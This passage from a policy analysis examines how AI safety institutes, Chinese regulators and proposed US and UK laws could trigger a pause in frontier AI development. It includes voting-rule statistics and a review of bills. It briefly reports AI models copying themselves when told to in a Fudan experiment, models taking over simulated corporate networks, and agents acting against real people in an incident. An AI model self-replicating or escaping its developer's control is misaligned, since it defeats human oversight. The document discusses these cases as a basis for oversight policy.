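$$P(X\ge k)=\sum_{i=k}^{6}\binom{6}{i}q^i(1-q)^{6-i}$$

where *q* is 0.7 for a dangerous model and 0.1 for a tolerable one. The last column of the table assumes, as in the earlier example, that the institutes test 24 models a year and that one of them is dangerous.

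| Votes needed | Dangerous models stopped | Tolerable models stopped | Share of pauses that are mistaken |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 6 | 99.9% | 47% | 92% |
| 2 of 6 | 99% | 11% | 73% |
| 3 of 6 | 93% | 1.6% | 28% |
| 4 of 6 | 74% | 0.1% | 4% |
| 5 of 6 | 42% | Under 0.01% | Under 1% |
| 6 of 6 | 12% | Under 0.001% | Under 1% |
| One institute alone | 70% | 10% | 77% |

A four-of-six rule detects slightly more dangers than a single institute and almost eliminates false alarms. Unanimity, which governments often want in international agreements, would miss seven dangers out of eight. A rule that lets any one institute start a pause would catch nearly every danger, but it would also stop almost half of the tolerable models.

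Requiring three of six votes may be better than requiring four. Over a year, it catches 0.19 more dangerous models on average and causes 0.34 more needless pauses. Three votes is the best rule if missing a dangerous model is between 1.8 and about 38 times as bad as pausing needlessly. Requiring only two makes sense only above that range.

### When the institutes share their mistakes

The gain depends on the institutes' errors being independent. If all six rely on the same test, they will all be right or wrong together, and any voting rule will have the same 70% detection rate and 10% false alarm rate as a single institute.

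Partial dependence is nearly as harmful. Suppose a common fault or shared evidence gives all six institutes the same verdict in a fifth of cases, and they judge independently in the rest. A four-of-six rule still detects about 74% of dangers, but its false-alarm rate rises from 0.1% to 2.1%. About 40% of its pauses would be mistaken, compared with 4% under full independence.

The institutes have been far from independent of one another in the network's joint tests. In the fraud and leaks part of the third exercise, Singapore ran the main tests on its own software, wrote the annotation guides and led the analysis. Adan and colleagues found that only Britain and Singapore ran models in all three exercises. Canada and Kenya have no recorded runs. Kenya wrote ten tasks about fraud and phishing, but Singapore ran them. The published reports may leave out some of what the smaller institutes did.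 Nine institutes put their names to the third report, but if each had cast a vote based on it, the result would have been much closer to one independent judgment than to nine.

Three members ran the hacking tests themselves. The European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise of the International Network* (2025) confirms that its AI Office was one of them, and the others were Australia and Britain. With three independent institutes and a two-vote rule, the detection rate would be 78% and the false alarm rate just under 3%, still much better than with one institute. A joint trigger might work better with three capable testers than with ten members who mostly read the same results.

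The network's main purpose is to make its members' methods alike, which a shared threshold requires, but using the same methods can hide errors. Singapore's faulty mathematics score came to light only because the other two teams had run the test with different code. If all three had used Singapore's code, they would have agreed on the wrong number. The institutes could get some of the benefits of both shared and independent methods by agreeing on the rules in advance, each writing its own software, and comparing the software only after they had voted.

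Requiring separate votes from several institutes would also limit the effect of national biases, such as those arising from CAISI's duty to American industry or Britain's small stake in that industry. This works less well if most of the voters share a bias, and they might, because the United States is the only member with much of the frontier industry to lose.

### Who could test the model

The institutes can vote on a new model only if they have tested it before release, and few members besides Britain, the United States and perhaps the EU could do that. A treaty that needed four votes would never produce a pause on an unreleased American model, because fewer than four institutes would have tested it.

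The institutes with access could share their evidence with the rest. More institutes could then judge what the results mean, but this would not add any checks on whether the results are right.

Another answer is to reverse the vote, so that a developer could continue only if four of the six institutes reported that they had found no danger. This would apply a proposal by Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil, described by Scholefield and colleagues, that developers should have to provide positive evidence of safety. If all six institutes tested the model, the rule would be the same as pausing at three alarms. But an institute without access couldn't report anything, so the developer would need to let in at least four. If only four tested the model, all four would have to clear it, and a tolerable model would pass only 66% of the time (0.9⁴). With six it would pass 98% of the time, so developers would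 want more governments to test their models.

This version would be demanding for developers, who would have to hand their most valuable product to six governments before launch. If people take a clearance to mean that the model is safe, they will also be relying on an assurance that UK AISI has said its tests can't provide.

### When the developer's own government refuses

Since most frontier developers are American, the duty to act at home would fall mainly on the United States. If it refused, the largest training runs would continue even if every other member kept its promises. The home government therefore has a veto in effect, whatever the voting rule. If it acted on half of the joint findings, a four-of-six trigger would stop about 37% of dangerous models, and perfect tests would raise that only to 50%.

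The current US administration, which opposes both slowing AI down and foreign regulation of American companies, would be a difficult partner. A treaty would bind the United States more firmly than an informal agreement, but it would need a two-thirds vote in the Senate, and presidents have withdrawn from treaties.

According to *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026), proposals for international limits have two main responses to a state that breaks its promise. One is the usual mix of sanctions and escalation to the United Nations Security Council. That can't do much here, because the United States and China can each veto the Council's resolutions.

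The other, technical answer is for the signatories to jointly hold digital keys to one another's AI infrastructure. Any one of them could then halt development everywhere by withholding its key, so the home government would lose its veto. This is the one-of-six rule from the table, which has a 47% false-alarm rate, and a government might also withhold its key over a trade dispute. The US government would have to accept all this before any keys were created.

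A joint finding by several institutes could have some force in Europe without American consent, because the European Commission could more easily defend a recall in court. However, a recall wouldn't stop training in the United States.

### Whether a joint finding makes refusal costlier

Governments may ignore a finding more easily when it comes from only one institute. In the example with 24 models, an alarm from a single institute means the model has about a 23% chance of being dangerous. If at least four of six independent institutes raise the alarm, the chance is about 96%. An official who dismissed the joint finding would be taking a much greater risk, and could hardly claim after a disaster that the evidence had been weak. That claim would be more plausible if the institutes shared a source of error in a fifth of cases, because the chance would then be only 60%.

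A network would also make publication harder to prevent. The officials who stopped CAISI from publishing couldn't have stopped the institutes in Singapore or France. They could still have tried to deny those institutes access to new models, so the protection works best for models the institutes have already tested.

But foreign support could backfire. A president who sees AI as a race might present the vote as an attempt by other countries to hold back American companies, and some voters would reward him for defying it. The accusation would be more plausible if CAISI had voted against the finding or officials had stopped it from voting.

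The treaty could require CAISI's vote to be one of the four. A president who refused to act would then be overruling his own experts as well as foreign ones. But under the same assumptions, this requirement would cut detection from 74% to 59%, and the White House could block any finding by telling CAISI to abstain. It would probably be better to count the votes equally and publish each institute's vote with its reasons. An American abstention would then be public, and Congress could ask CAISI's director to explain it.

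## Chinese regulators and safety bodies

China doesn't belong to the international network of AI safety institutes, so a joint finding by the network's members wouldn't stop any Chinese developer. But a long American pause would need a matching Chinese pause, because the best Chinese open-weight models are only months behind the frontier.

### Who could give the order

China's main AI regulator is the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), which registers generative AI services and can have them suspended. It is both a state agency and the office of a Communist Party commission on internet affairs that Xi Jinping chairs. The CAC shares the work with other departments, and issued the main rules on generative AI in 2023 with six of them, including the economic planning commission and the ministries for industry, science and public security. The State Council (China's cabinet) and the Party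 leadership can overrule any of these bodies.

The technical expertise is mostly elsewhere:

- The *China AI Safety and Development Association* (CnAISDA) is a group of universities, laboratories and state research institutes, launched in February 2025 as China's counterpart to the foreign institutes.
- The *Shanghai AI Laboratory*, a state-backed research centre, tests models for severe risks. It also trains its own.
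- *TC260*, the national standards committee for cybersecurity, writes the technical requirements that companies use to satisfy the CAC.

None of the three can order a developer to stop. TC260 has the most influence on what companies do, because a service that fails its requirements will struggle to register.

### Whether the rules reach training

China's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023) apply to services offered to the public in mainland China, including through programming interfaces. Article 2 exempts companies and research bodies that develop or use the technology without offering it to the public. A company could therefore train a very capable model and use it for its own AI research without coming under these rules.

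Under Article 17, companies offering the public a service that could influence public opinion or mobilise people need a security assessment and must file the service's algorithm with the authorities. Article 19 requires providers to explain their training data and algorithms to inspectors and give them technical help. This is more than UK AISI or CAISI can demand, though it is less specific than the EU rules, which mention source code and weights. Article 21 lets the authorities order a provider to suspend its service if a violation is serious or the provider refuses to correct it.

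Article 7 does mention pre-training, requiring providers to use lawful data and base models, respect intellectual property and improve the quality of their data. A determined regulator might use these requirements to interfere with a training run, for instance by ordering a company to replace its data. But the article doesn't address dangerous abilities, and the heaviest penalty the measures themselves create is still suspension of the service.

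Zou and Zhang, two scholars in Sydney and Beijing, describe the aim of China's generative AI rules as reducing the risks of public-facing services, particularly risks to content safety. TC260's *Basic Security Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Service* (2024) requires a model to refuse at least 95% of a set of questions that it shouldn't answer, and most of the risks it lists concern content, such as subversion, discrimination and false information. A model could easily meet these requirements and still have dangerous capabilities, such as the ability to take over a company's network.

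China's amended Cybersecurity Law came into force on January 1, 2026, with higher fines and a wider reach over conduct abroad, according to the Library of Congress' *China* (2026). The new Article 20, quoted in *China AI Governance Triangle* from the University of Hong Kong (HKU), commits the state to support AI research and computing infrastructure and to strengthen "risk monitoring, assessment, and security supervision". The article states policy but gives nobody a new power to stop a developer. HKU expects requirements for AI safety assessments to follow, which could create such a power later.

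The newest rules, in force since July 2026, cover human-like AI services such as companion chatbots. The CAC's December 2025 draft applied to services offered to the public and mainly addressed emotional dependence, children and banned content. It required a security assessment once a service had a million registered users or 100,000 monthly users. Because those thresholds are based on user numbers, they would miss a dangerous model available only to its developer's staff.

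On paper, Chinese regulators can pause releases but have no clear power over training or internal use. The European Commission is in much the same position.

### Orders that don't need a published rule

The Chinese state can do more than its written rules specify. Between late July 2021 and April 2022, its press and publications regulator approved no new video games. It announced no formal ban, but games can't legally go on sale in China without approval, so this in effect paused releases across the industry for more than eight months. The CAC could probably do the same to AI by accepting no new filings. Developers could still train models, just as game studios could keep working, and could release those models abroad.

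The CAC has also interfered with the supply of computing power. The *Financial Times* reported in September 2025 that the CAC had told China's biggest technology companies to stop testing and ordering Nvidia's RTX Pro 6000D AI chip. The aim was apparently to promote Chinese chips, and nothing suggests that safety played a part. Still, the CAC reached most of the leading developers at once without publishing a rule. It could tell them to stop large training runs in the same way, though that would be a much bigger step.

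A Chinese developer that received such an instruction would be very unlikely to challenge it in court, whereas an American one would probably seek a restraining order within days. This makes Chinese authority the strongest of any country discussed here, but it also makes promises about its use hard to believe. If the leadership can stop an industry without a rule, it can let work resume the same way, and a foreign government has no text to hold it to.

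### What the safety frameworks say about stopping

Chinese experts have described severe AI risks in terms similar to those their British colleagues use. TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework* (2024) warns that future systems might acquire resources, copy themselves and try to seize control from humans, and a second version in September 2025 put more emphasis on loss of control. Both versions are guidance, and neither specifies a test result at which a developer has to stop.

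In July 2025, the Shanghai AI Laboratory published a *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework*, written with Concordia AI, a Beijing consultancy that works on AI safety. The framework sets two kinds of threshold. A yellow line is an early warning, and a model that crosses it needs stronger safeguards and a more limited release. A red line marks an unacceptable risk, and crossing it calls for suspending development, deployment or both.

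This is closer to a trigger than anything that UK AISI or CAISI has published, because it ties a result to a stop, which can include stopping development. But it is voluntary and applies to one company or laboratory at a time. A developer that adopts it would judge its own model, much as OpenAI does under its own framework. If the CAC made the red lines a condition of registration, they would bind every developer with a public service in China, but there is little sign that it plans to.

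### Tests of severe risks

The laboratory tested its framework the same month on a range of Chinese and foreign models. No model crossed a red line, and none crossed the yellow line for hacking or uncontrolled AI research. Most were in the yellow zone for persuasion, and the testers could not rule out that most were also in the yellow zone for biology and chemistry. The hacking result is badly out of date, because several models have since taken over a simulated corporate network, but the tests show that a Chinese institution can run this kind of evaluation and will publish unwelcome results.

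Pan and colleagues at Fudan University reported a more alarming result in December 2024, in *Frontier AI systems have surpassed the self-replicating red line*. They gave two open-weight models tools to operate a computer and told them to make a working copy of themselves. Meta's Llama 3.1 70B succeeded in 50% of trials and Alibaba's Qwen2.5 72B in 90%. The models already had access to their own weights, and nobody was trying to stop them, so the experiment shows less about escape than the paper's title implies. No pause followed in China or anywhere else.

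Specialists disagree about how significant this work is. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, argued in *China's Views on AI Safety Are Changing—Quickly* (2024) that concern about severe risks had spread from scientists to the Party's policy documents, but that it was not yet clear whether regulation would follow. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) traces CnAISDA to influential scientists who take the risks seriously, but describes it as mainly representing China abroad and lacking a clear mandate to test models at home.

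The behaviour of Chinese companies gives more support to the doubters. The Future of Life Institute gave DeepSeek and Zhipu (now Z.ai) failing grades in its summer 2025 safety index, though the grades relied heavily on what companies disclose, and Chinese companies disclose little. In CAISI's tests a year later, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 never refused to write an exploit. The scientists are probably sincere, but they have probably had much less influence on developers than the officials who check content. That could change quickly if the leadership adopted the scientists' view, because it faces few obstacles in turning a decision into orders to companies.

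### How the Chinese bodies measure up

| Condition | Chinese position in late 2026 |
|---|---|
| Access | Good for public services. Scientists can also download open-weight models. No known right to see a model during training |
| Evidence | Some serious published tests, but not of the newest models, and no known link between those tests and regulators' decisions |
| Authority | Very strong in practice, weaker in the published rules |
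| Neutrality | Doubtful. The same authorities promote the national industry |
| Permanence | The CAC is secure. Its policies can change overnight |
| Independence | None from the Party leadership |
| Reach | Developers in China, and foreign services only by blocking them |

CAISI has some of the same weaknesses, but when its publications were halted, reporters found out and members of Congress objected. If the CAC told the Shanghai AI Laboratory to withhold a result, outsiders would probably never hear of it.

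This weakness matters most to foreigners. A Chinese developer can obey the regulator without trusting it, but an American developer asked to stop because its Chinese rivals have stopped would want proof beyond an announcement from Beijing.

### The dialogue and the incident channel

The Chinese and US governments have started to talk about AI risks. The Chinese foreign ministry confirmed a formal dialogue in May 2026, after President Trump's visit to Beijing (South China Morning Post, 2026). The details came with Xi's state visit to Washington in late September.

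ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes official accounts from both governments. Each announced a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits, a further exchange in or by November, and a bilateral channel for reporting incidents. The White House said the two sides had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", according to Berkowitz (2026) in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, but the Chinese statement uses "AI" throughout.

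They also placed the dialogue within the trade talks. China's commerce ministry, quoted in Global Times' *China, US agree to convene the next AI dialogue*, named Vice Premier He Lifeng and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent as the dialogue's leaders and said they had already held a first session. It helps that both men can speak for their governments, but the arrangement also puts AI safety beside tariffs and chip controls, where either side might trade it for something else.

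Neither government explained what counts as an incident, how the channel would work or which agency would run it, according to VietNamNet's *Mỹ và Trung Quốc thiết lập đường dây nóng*. Trump said that he and Xi had spent little time on AI, and had spent most of that time on his new name for it.

Specialists have tried to fill in the gaps. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, the consultant Paul Triolo suggests that one government might notify the other when an AI agent gains unauthorised access to computers in either country. He thinks this would take:

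- a duty on the main AI companies in each country to report serious incidents to their own government;
- an agreed threshold for telling the other government;
- technical staff to run the channel, perhaps in the existing safety institutes.

Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects the two sides to concentrate on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. His colleague Melanie Sisson distinguishes accidents during AI research from deliberate attacks. The accidents would matter more for a pause, since they might show that developers are losing control of their models. A government would also be most reluctant to report these accidents to a rival, because doing so would reveal what its companies are working on.

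Even a working channel would carry only news. It obliges neither government to respond, and an incident report usually arrives after the damage.

### What happened in November

On November 10, before the next meeting, Bessent said that the two sides expected to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Such an exchange would have been a step towards the shared test that any joint trigger needs.

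Six days later the US Commerce Department restricted China's remote access to advanced chips, including chips in overseas data centres that Chinese companies rent. Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) reports that two Chinese ministries objected.

Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on November 19, during a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders. The official Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), reports that Xi called for more coordination on AI safety risks and for AI to remain under human control, but it does not mention the dialogue or the incident channel. In a speech at the summit, Trump said that the United States opposed any "globalist" regulation of AI, according to Veja's *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA para manter a IA*.

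Bessent reported the main result the next day. He said the leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, and that AI should not carry out major military actions autonomously. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, points out that neither side has explained how this would work. The agreement covers how armed forces use finished systems, so it has little bearing on training or release.

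Trump sounded warmer after he got home. In *Bessent*, Frudd (2026) quotes him as saying that both leaders wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes", but not if they would "destroy trillions of dollars of value". He would presumably object to an industry-wide pause on those grounds. It isn't clear whether there was a separate session of the dialogue in November, or whether anyone settled the details of the channel. Trump and Xi were expected to meet again in December, at the G20 summit in Miami.

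Chris McGuire, a former US National Security Council official, told a panel that September's limited results might be close to the most that US-China relations allow. China is close enough to the lead in AI to believe it can catch up, which gives it a reason to avoid limits. Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University thinks a realistic goal for now is to discuss how each country sees the risks. Neither expects anything like a shared trigger soon, and the November meetings support that view.

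### Whether either country would act on the other's finding

A finding that a Chinese model is dangerous currently gives Washington a reason to speed up. After Shenzhen, Bessent called Chinese models dangerous, blamed them for AI-based cyberattacks, and said the best defence was for American laboratories to continue at the frontier. If Chinese testers found a danger in an American model, Beijing might reason the same way.

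Mistrust also weakens the evidence. Take the earlier example in which one model in 24 is dangerous. Suppose Washington believes that Beijing would raise an alarm over 80% of dangerous American models, but also over 40% of tolerable ones in the hope of slowing a competitor. (These rates are invented.) An alarm would then raise the probability of danger from about 4% to only 8%:

$$\frac{0.8\times\frac{1}{24}}{0.8\times\frac{1}{24}+0.4\times\frac{23}{24}}=0.08$$

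Beijing could make its alarms more believable by stopping its own developers whenever it raised one. False alarms would then set back Chinese companies, so suppose the rate of false alarms fell to 5% and the rate of correct ones to 70%. The same calculation gives a 38% chance that an alarm is correct, which would justify a pause if missing a danger were about twice as bad as stopping needlessly. This works only if Washington can verify that Chinese training has stopped, and the Chinese system's greatest weakness is its lack of transparency to outsiders. China would have the same difficulty verifying a secret American order to stop, though probably less with a public order that companies were fighting in court.

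Because the United States is trying to limit China's access to chips, Chinese officials could reasonably suspect that an American call for both countries to pause AI development is another attempt to hold China back.

Neither government has to rely on the other's findings, however, because each can test its own country's models. If Beijing warned that an American model could escape its developer's control, CAISI could try to repeat the result with better access than the Chinese testers had. The Shanghai AI Laboratory could do the same for an American warning about Kimi K3. The foreign finding would then serve as a tip, and the home government would base any order to stop on its own evidence. The two governments could share such tips through the incident channel if they agreed to include test results as well as accidents. Each would still need officials willing to act on what their own testers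 found.

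## Proposals to give the institutes more power

Lawmakers and campaigners in America and Britain have proposed changes ranging from giving the institutes a secure budget to letting them stop AI training. None had become law by early December 2026. The bill with the widest support might make it harder for a government to act on an institute's finding.

### A secure existence and more money

The AI Security and Innovation Act would write CAISI into law as the Center for AI Security and Innovation. AIP's *AI Security and Innovation Act of 2026* (2026) lists five Republican and two Democratic co-sponsors. The House Science Committee approved the bill unanimously on June 25, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). The bill would authorise $20 million a year, twice CAISI's regular budget. Its sponsor, Representative Jay Obernolte of California,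 called that insufficient and proposed $100 million in an amendment, but withdrew it because nobody yet knew how much the centre needed.

The U.S. House text of the *AI Security and Innovation Act* (2026) would give CAISI's director a place in any White House interagency process on AI policy and allow the director to send assessments directly to the National Security Council. That would have helped in June 2026, when nobody from CAISI seems to have taken part in the first discussions about Fable 5.

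The rest of the bill keeps testing voluntary and gives the director no regulatory or enforcement power, and the whole section expires five years after enactment. The bill would give CAISI more protection than it has now, but developers planning data centres for the 2030s would still take the expiry date into account.

A confidentiality clause matters more for a trigger, because it stops any American government from regulating an activity using information that a developer gave the centre about it. If the centre tested a borrowed model and found it dangerous, and the commerce secretary then restricted the model, the developer could argue that the order relied on information it supplied voluntarily. The government could answer that the centre produced the test result itself. The clause doesn't settle which argument is right, so the bill would give developers a new ground for fighting an order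 in court.

The White House supports putting CAISI into law, though perhaps not for its testing work. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, told the committee that CAISI should focus on developing standards, according to MeriTalk's *Obernolte Plans to Introduce Bill to Permanently Establish CAISI*. MeriTalk reported that a bipartisan Senate bill from February, the Future of AI Innovation Act, would also put CAISI into law.

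On June 4, Obernolte and Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a discussion draft of a larger proposal, the Great American AI Act. The draft would give CAISI $100 million a year for three years, plus fees from large developers and from the auditors CAISI would license, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary Great American Artificial Intelligence Act (Discussion Draft)*. The fees would reduce CAISI's dependence on Congress by making it rely more on the companies it tests.

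The draft would also move CAISI out of NIST while keeping it in the Commerce Department. Transformer reports that some lawmakers have considered the departments of Energy, War or State instead, because Commerce exists to promote economic growth. Energy looks like the best of these for neutrality. The Department of War (the Pentagon) is still in court against Anthropic.

Hendrix (2026), in *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*, reports that consumer groups and the AFL-CIO, the main federation of American unions, quickly criticised the draft over its plan to override state laws on AI development for three years. The sponsors then split the draft into smaller bills. None had reached the House floor by mid-September, according to Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*.

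### Compulsory access

British ministers have moved slightly towards compulsory testing. In August 2026 the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said that the government would consider regulation to require testing before deployment if it seemed likely to help, according to ITPro's *Reports*. He said he didn't want to be "obsessing only with the mechanism", and he pointed to Britain's access to unreleased models. The following month, Anthropic withheld an unreleased model from UK AISI.

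A law would have to define what developers must hand over. eWEEK asks whether a test should cover only the base model or an agent with tools, passwords and network access. Testing the agent seems necessary, because the agents in UK AISI's July incident could act against real people only through their internet connection. A law meant to support a pause on training would also have to cover unfinished models.

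Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights went further on September 14, calling for a comprehensive AI bill and a single regulator. UK AISI could send its findings to that regulator. Narayan could not name any regulator able to stop a training run. The government's AI update, published a week before the committee's call, listed no frontier AI bill.

The draft Great American AI Act would require developers to give access to private auditors rather than to CAISI. A developer with more than $500 million in revenue would have to hire an auditor licensed by CAISI and give it enough access to company materials to carry out the audit. CAISI would receive the audits. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan (2026) argues that private organisations are more agile than a federal regulator, which may well be true. However, a developer would choose its own auditor, and many auditors would lack the classified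 knowledge needed to test models for biological weapons risks.

The Federation of American Scientists recommends that the Defense Department bring in federally funded research centres, such as MITRE or MIT Lincoln Laboratory, as outside assessors for the classified hacking tests under President Trump's June order. Their contracts with the government restrict outside work, so they don't depend on developers' money. This would improve the evidence and make favouritism less likely, though only for hacking.

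### Publishing and certifying a finding

None of these proposals would require CAISI to publish its findings. The AI Security and Innovation Act says only that the director "may" release an evaluation, so the White House could tell the director to withhold one without violating the bill.

The draft Great American AI Act puts most of the duty to publish on developers. They would have to describe the risks of each new model when they release it. They would also have to report serious incidents to CAISI within 15 days, or within 24 hours if somebody might soon die or suffer serious injury. State attorneys general could ask for copies of the incident reports and the audits. This might help protect CAISI's independence, because the White House could no longer be the only recipient of reports about problems.

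Formal certification would go further than publication by requiring a named official to respond to the institute's certificate. The Federation of American Scientists' plan is similar in that outside assessors would advise and cleared federal agencies would make the final decision, but it doesn't require the agencies to explain a refusal.

Aviation has a stronger rule. The transportation secretary must reply in writing within 90 days to each recommendation from the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates American air accidents. A similar clause for CAISI would be a few lines long and would set a much shorter deadline.

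### Power to block a release

Some developers have asked for binding rules. In an essay on June 10, 2026, Dario Amodei supported giving the government power to block dangerous deployments. OpenAI called for mandatory national safety rules on September 9, according to Reuters. Mandatory rules appeal to a company partly because they would also bind its rivals, but they needn't include a power to stop anyone. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that the Leadership Now Project, a group of business leaders, asked in November for authority to halt the deployment of catastrophically risky models.

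The FRONTIER Act is the main American bill that would let the government order a pause. According to BillTrack50, the commerce secretary could issue emergency orders to suspend or restrict the development or deployment of frontier models that pose an imminent catastrophic risk. *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, 2026) presents the bill as part of the same framework as the June draft. PolicyRisk puts the maximum civil penalty for disobeying an order at $10 million and adds that criminal penalties are possible. The criminal penalties would probably matter more to the largest developers.

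The definitions in the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) show how far an order could reach:

- A frontier model is one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and a company counts as a frontier developer once it has started such a run.
- A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's work on a model, or its storage, use or deployment of one, will contribute to a disaster. The disaster must kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident.
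- An imminent catastrophic risk is a "present or impending" one.

An order could therefore cover training and internal use as well as release, which goes beyond the European Commission's clear powers. The word "present" may also make the power wider than it sounds, because a risk can exist today even if the disaster is years away. A developer would surely argue, though, that "imminent" means soon.

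But the definition concerns a particular developer and its model. To stop the industry, the secretary would need evidence about each company, or at least a good argument that the companies' models were alike. A political appointee would also be making the decision. CAISI could supply evidence, but the bill gives the job of licensing auditors to a new under secretary for AI security, whom the commerce secretary would appoint.

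The bill would also require auditors to go beyond reporting findings and decide whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risks. Test results can't settle that question, and private auditors have no obvious right to decide it for everyone else.

The bill has moved slowly. Kelley's *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act* (2026) reports that after the Hugging Face break-in, Representative Suhas Subramanyam wanted the committee to take up the bill in September and add rules on containing models. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists it as pending in the House Energy and Commerce Committee. By December Trahan was rewriting it, possibly without Obernolte, and adding audit requirements for AI systems that help build new models.

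Bills that have not passed lapse when the new Congress meets in January 2027. Democrats will then have at least 259 House seats and 56 Senate seats. That is enough to pass a bill in the House, but not to reach the 60 votes usually needed to end a Senate debate or the two-thirds majorities needed to override a veto.

### Power to stop the industry

ControlAI, the campaign group behind the proposed power to shut down data centres in an emergency, wants to turn UK AISI into a regulator. Its proposal, *A New Regulator for Advanced AI Systems*, would require a licence for training runs above 10²⁵ operations, for data centres above 10¹⁷ operations a second, and for applications built on licensed models. A board could order the shutdown of a model or application.

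The data-centre threshold is so low that a centre just above it would need about three years (10²⁵ ÷ 10¹⁷ = 10⁸ seconds) to complete the smallest training run that needs a licence. Many centres that could never train a frontier model would have to apply, but developers would find it harder to split a run among small sites.

A licensing body could call a pause by stopping issuing training licences, so it wouldn't need a separate power to do so. Licensing power would give UK AISI access and authority within Britain. It would do less for independence, because the regulator would stay under the department that promotes the AI industry. The plan also bans AI systems from improving other AI systems. Frontier developers already use their models this way every day, so this ban would be a lasting prohibition rather than a pause.

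Alex Sobel presented the Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill to the Commons on September 8. The draft text, ControlAI's *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill*, gives the home secretary three main powers:

- *Inspection.* Inspectors can enter business premises, demand access to any AI system and test it.
- *Suspension notices.* The home secretary can stop an activity if somebody has probably broken the Act, or is likely to, and continuing might contribute to superintelligence. The draft sets no maximum length.
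- *Emergency directions.* The home secretary can stop an activity for up to six months, even if nobody has broken the law, when a dangerous ability in a developer's system is reaching a level that threatens national security. Hacking is one of the listed abilities.

An emergency direction is close to the order that a trigger needs. It can cover training, and it must state the evidence or assessment behind it, which a finding by UK AISI could supply. The power belongs to the home secretary, so it would also sit outside the department that promotes AI. But the home secretary may always decline to use it. Each direction goes to one person or company, though the test of "approaching" a dangerous level is loose enough that several developers could meet it at once.

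The draft's main weakness is its limited territorial reach. A company commits an offence only if a substantial part of the work takes place in Britain, so OpenAI could ignore a direction about a model it trains in Texas. However, the draft requires ministers to seek an international ban.

The bill's permanent rules are much harsher than a pause. Anyone who intentionally works on superintelligence could go to prison for life, as could anyone who works on automating AI research. The UK government declined to support the bill and called a ban the wrong approach, but it was exploring narrower measures on national security risks (Figueiredo, 2026, *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI*).

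| Proposal | Status in December 2026 | Conditions it would help to meet | What a trigger would still lack |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Security and Innovation Act | Approved by a House committee | Permanence, for five years | Access by right, and any duty to act |
| Draft Great American AI Act | Split into smaller bills | Access (through auditors), evidence, permanence, some independence | A duty to act on an audit |
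| Federation of American Scientists' plan | Recommendation only | Evidence, some neutrality | Access by right, and any duty to act |
| Compulsory testing in Britain | Ministers have not ruled it out | Access | Everything after the test |
| FRONTIER Act | In a House committee, under revision | Access, authority | Independence, and one order for everyone |
| ControlAI's regulator | Campaign proposal | Access, authority | Independence and reach |
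| Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill | No government support | Access, authority, some neutrality | Independence and reach |

None of these proposals would bind developers in China. The AI Security and Innovation Act lets the centre share information with foreign institutes, except those in adversary countries. Representative Sam Liccardo, by contrast, plans a bill that would let American laboratories, universities and think tanks work with Chinese counterparts on shared tests and verification methods.

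### A trigger by agreement

Developers could also create a trigger without giving an institute any new power, by agreeing beforehand to stop when it makes a defined finding. The agreement would have to specify at least the following:

1. *The finding.* It should name the test, the number of runs and the score, for instance 14 successes in 40 runs on a particular cyber range. It also needs a way to replace the test, because models can solve even a hard range within months.
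2. *The tester.* It should name the institute, the access each developer must provide, and a substitute in case officials stop the institute from reporting.
3. *The stop.* The rule might cover every training run above 10²⁶ operations. It has to deal with runs already under way, and with a developer that splits one large run into several small ones.
4. *The deadline.* A developer needs time to save an unfinished run safely, but probably days and not weeks.
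5. *Verification.* Somebody must inspect computing records at each company.
6. *The penalty.* Each developer could deposit money that it loses if it cheats. If cheating would earn $2 billion and inspectors would catch it half the time, the deposit must exceed $4 billion (2 ÷ 0.5).
7. *Outsiders.* Signatories will want to resume if a developer that didn't sign catches up with them.
8. *The end.* The agreement must set out when and how work resumes.

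An agreement like this could outlast a president more easily than an executive order could, and the confidentiality clause in the AI Security and Innovation Act probably wouldn't obstruct it. That clause restricts governments, and developers could consent in advance to the publication of findings. But a developer that expects to win the race has little reason to sign.

### The antitrust problem

Separate contracts between each developer and the institute would reduce the antitrust risk that Felstead describes, but less than one might hope. In *Interstate Circuit v. United States* (1939), a cinema manager sent the same letter to eight film distributors and named all eight as recipients. The Supreme Court held that the distributors had joined a conspiracy because each knew that the plan needed the others to take part, even though nobody proved that they had talked to each other. A developer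 signing a pause contract would likewise know that the pause needed the other developers to take part.

The developers could ask the Justice Department for a business review letter, which states whether the department currently intends to sue. The letter wouldn't stop private plaintiffs from suing, and a later administration could reverse the department's position.

Congress could solve the antitrust problem by exempting a pause. The draft Great American AI Act would extend until 2035 a law that lets companies share cybersecurity information without violating antitrust law. A similar exemption for a pause would be simple to write but harder to pass, because a pause could take products off the market, while sharing information about hackers doesn't.

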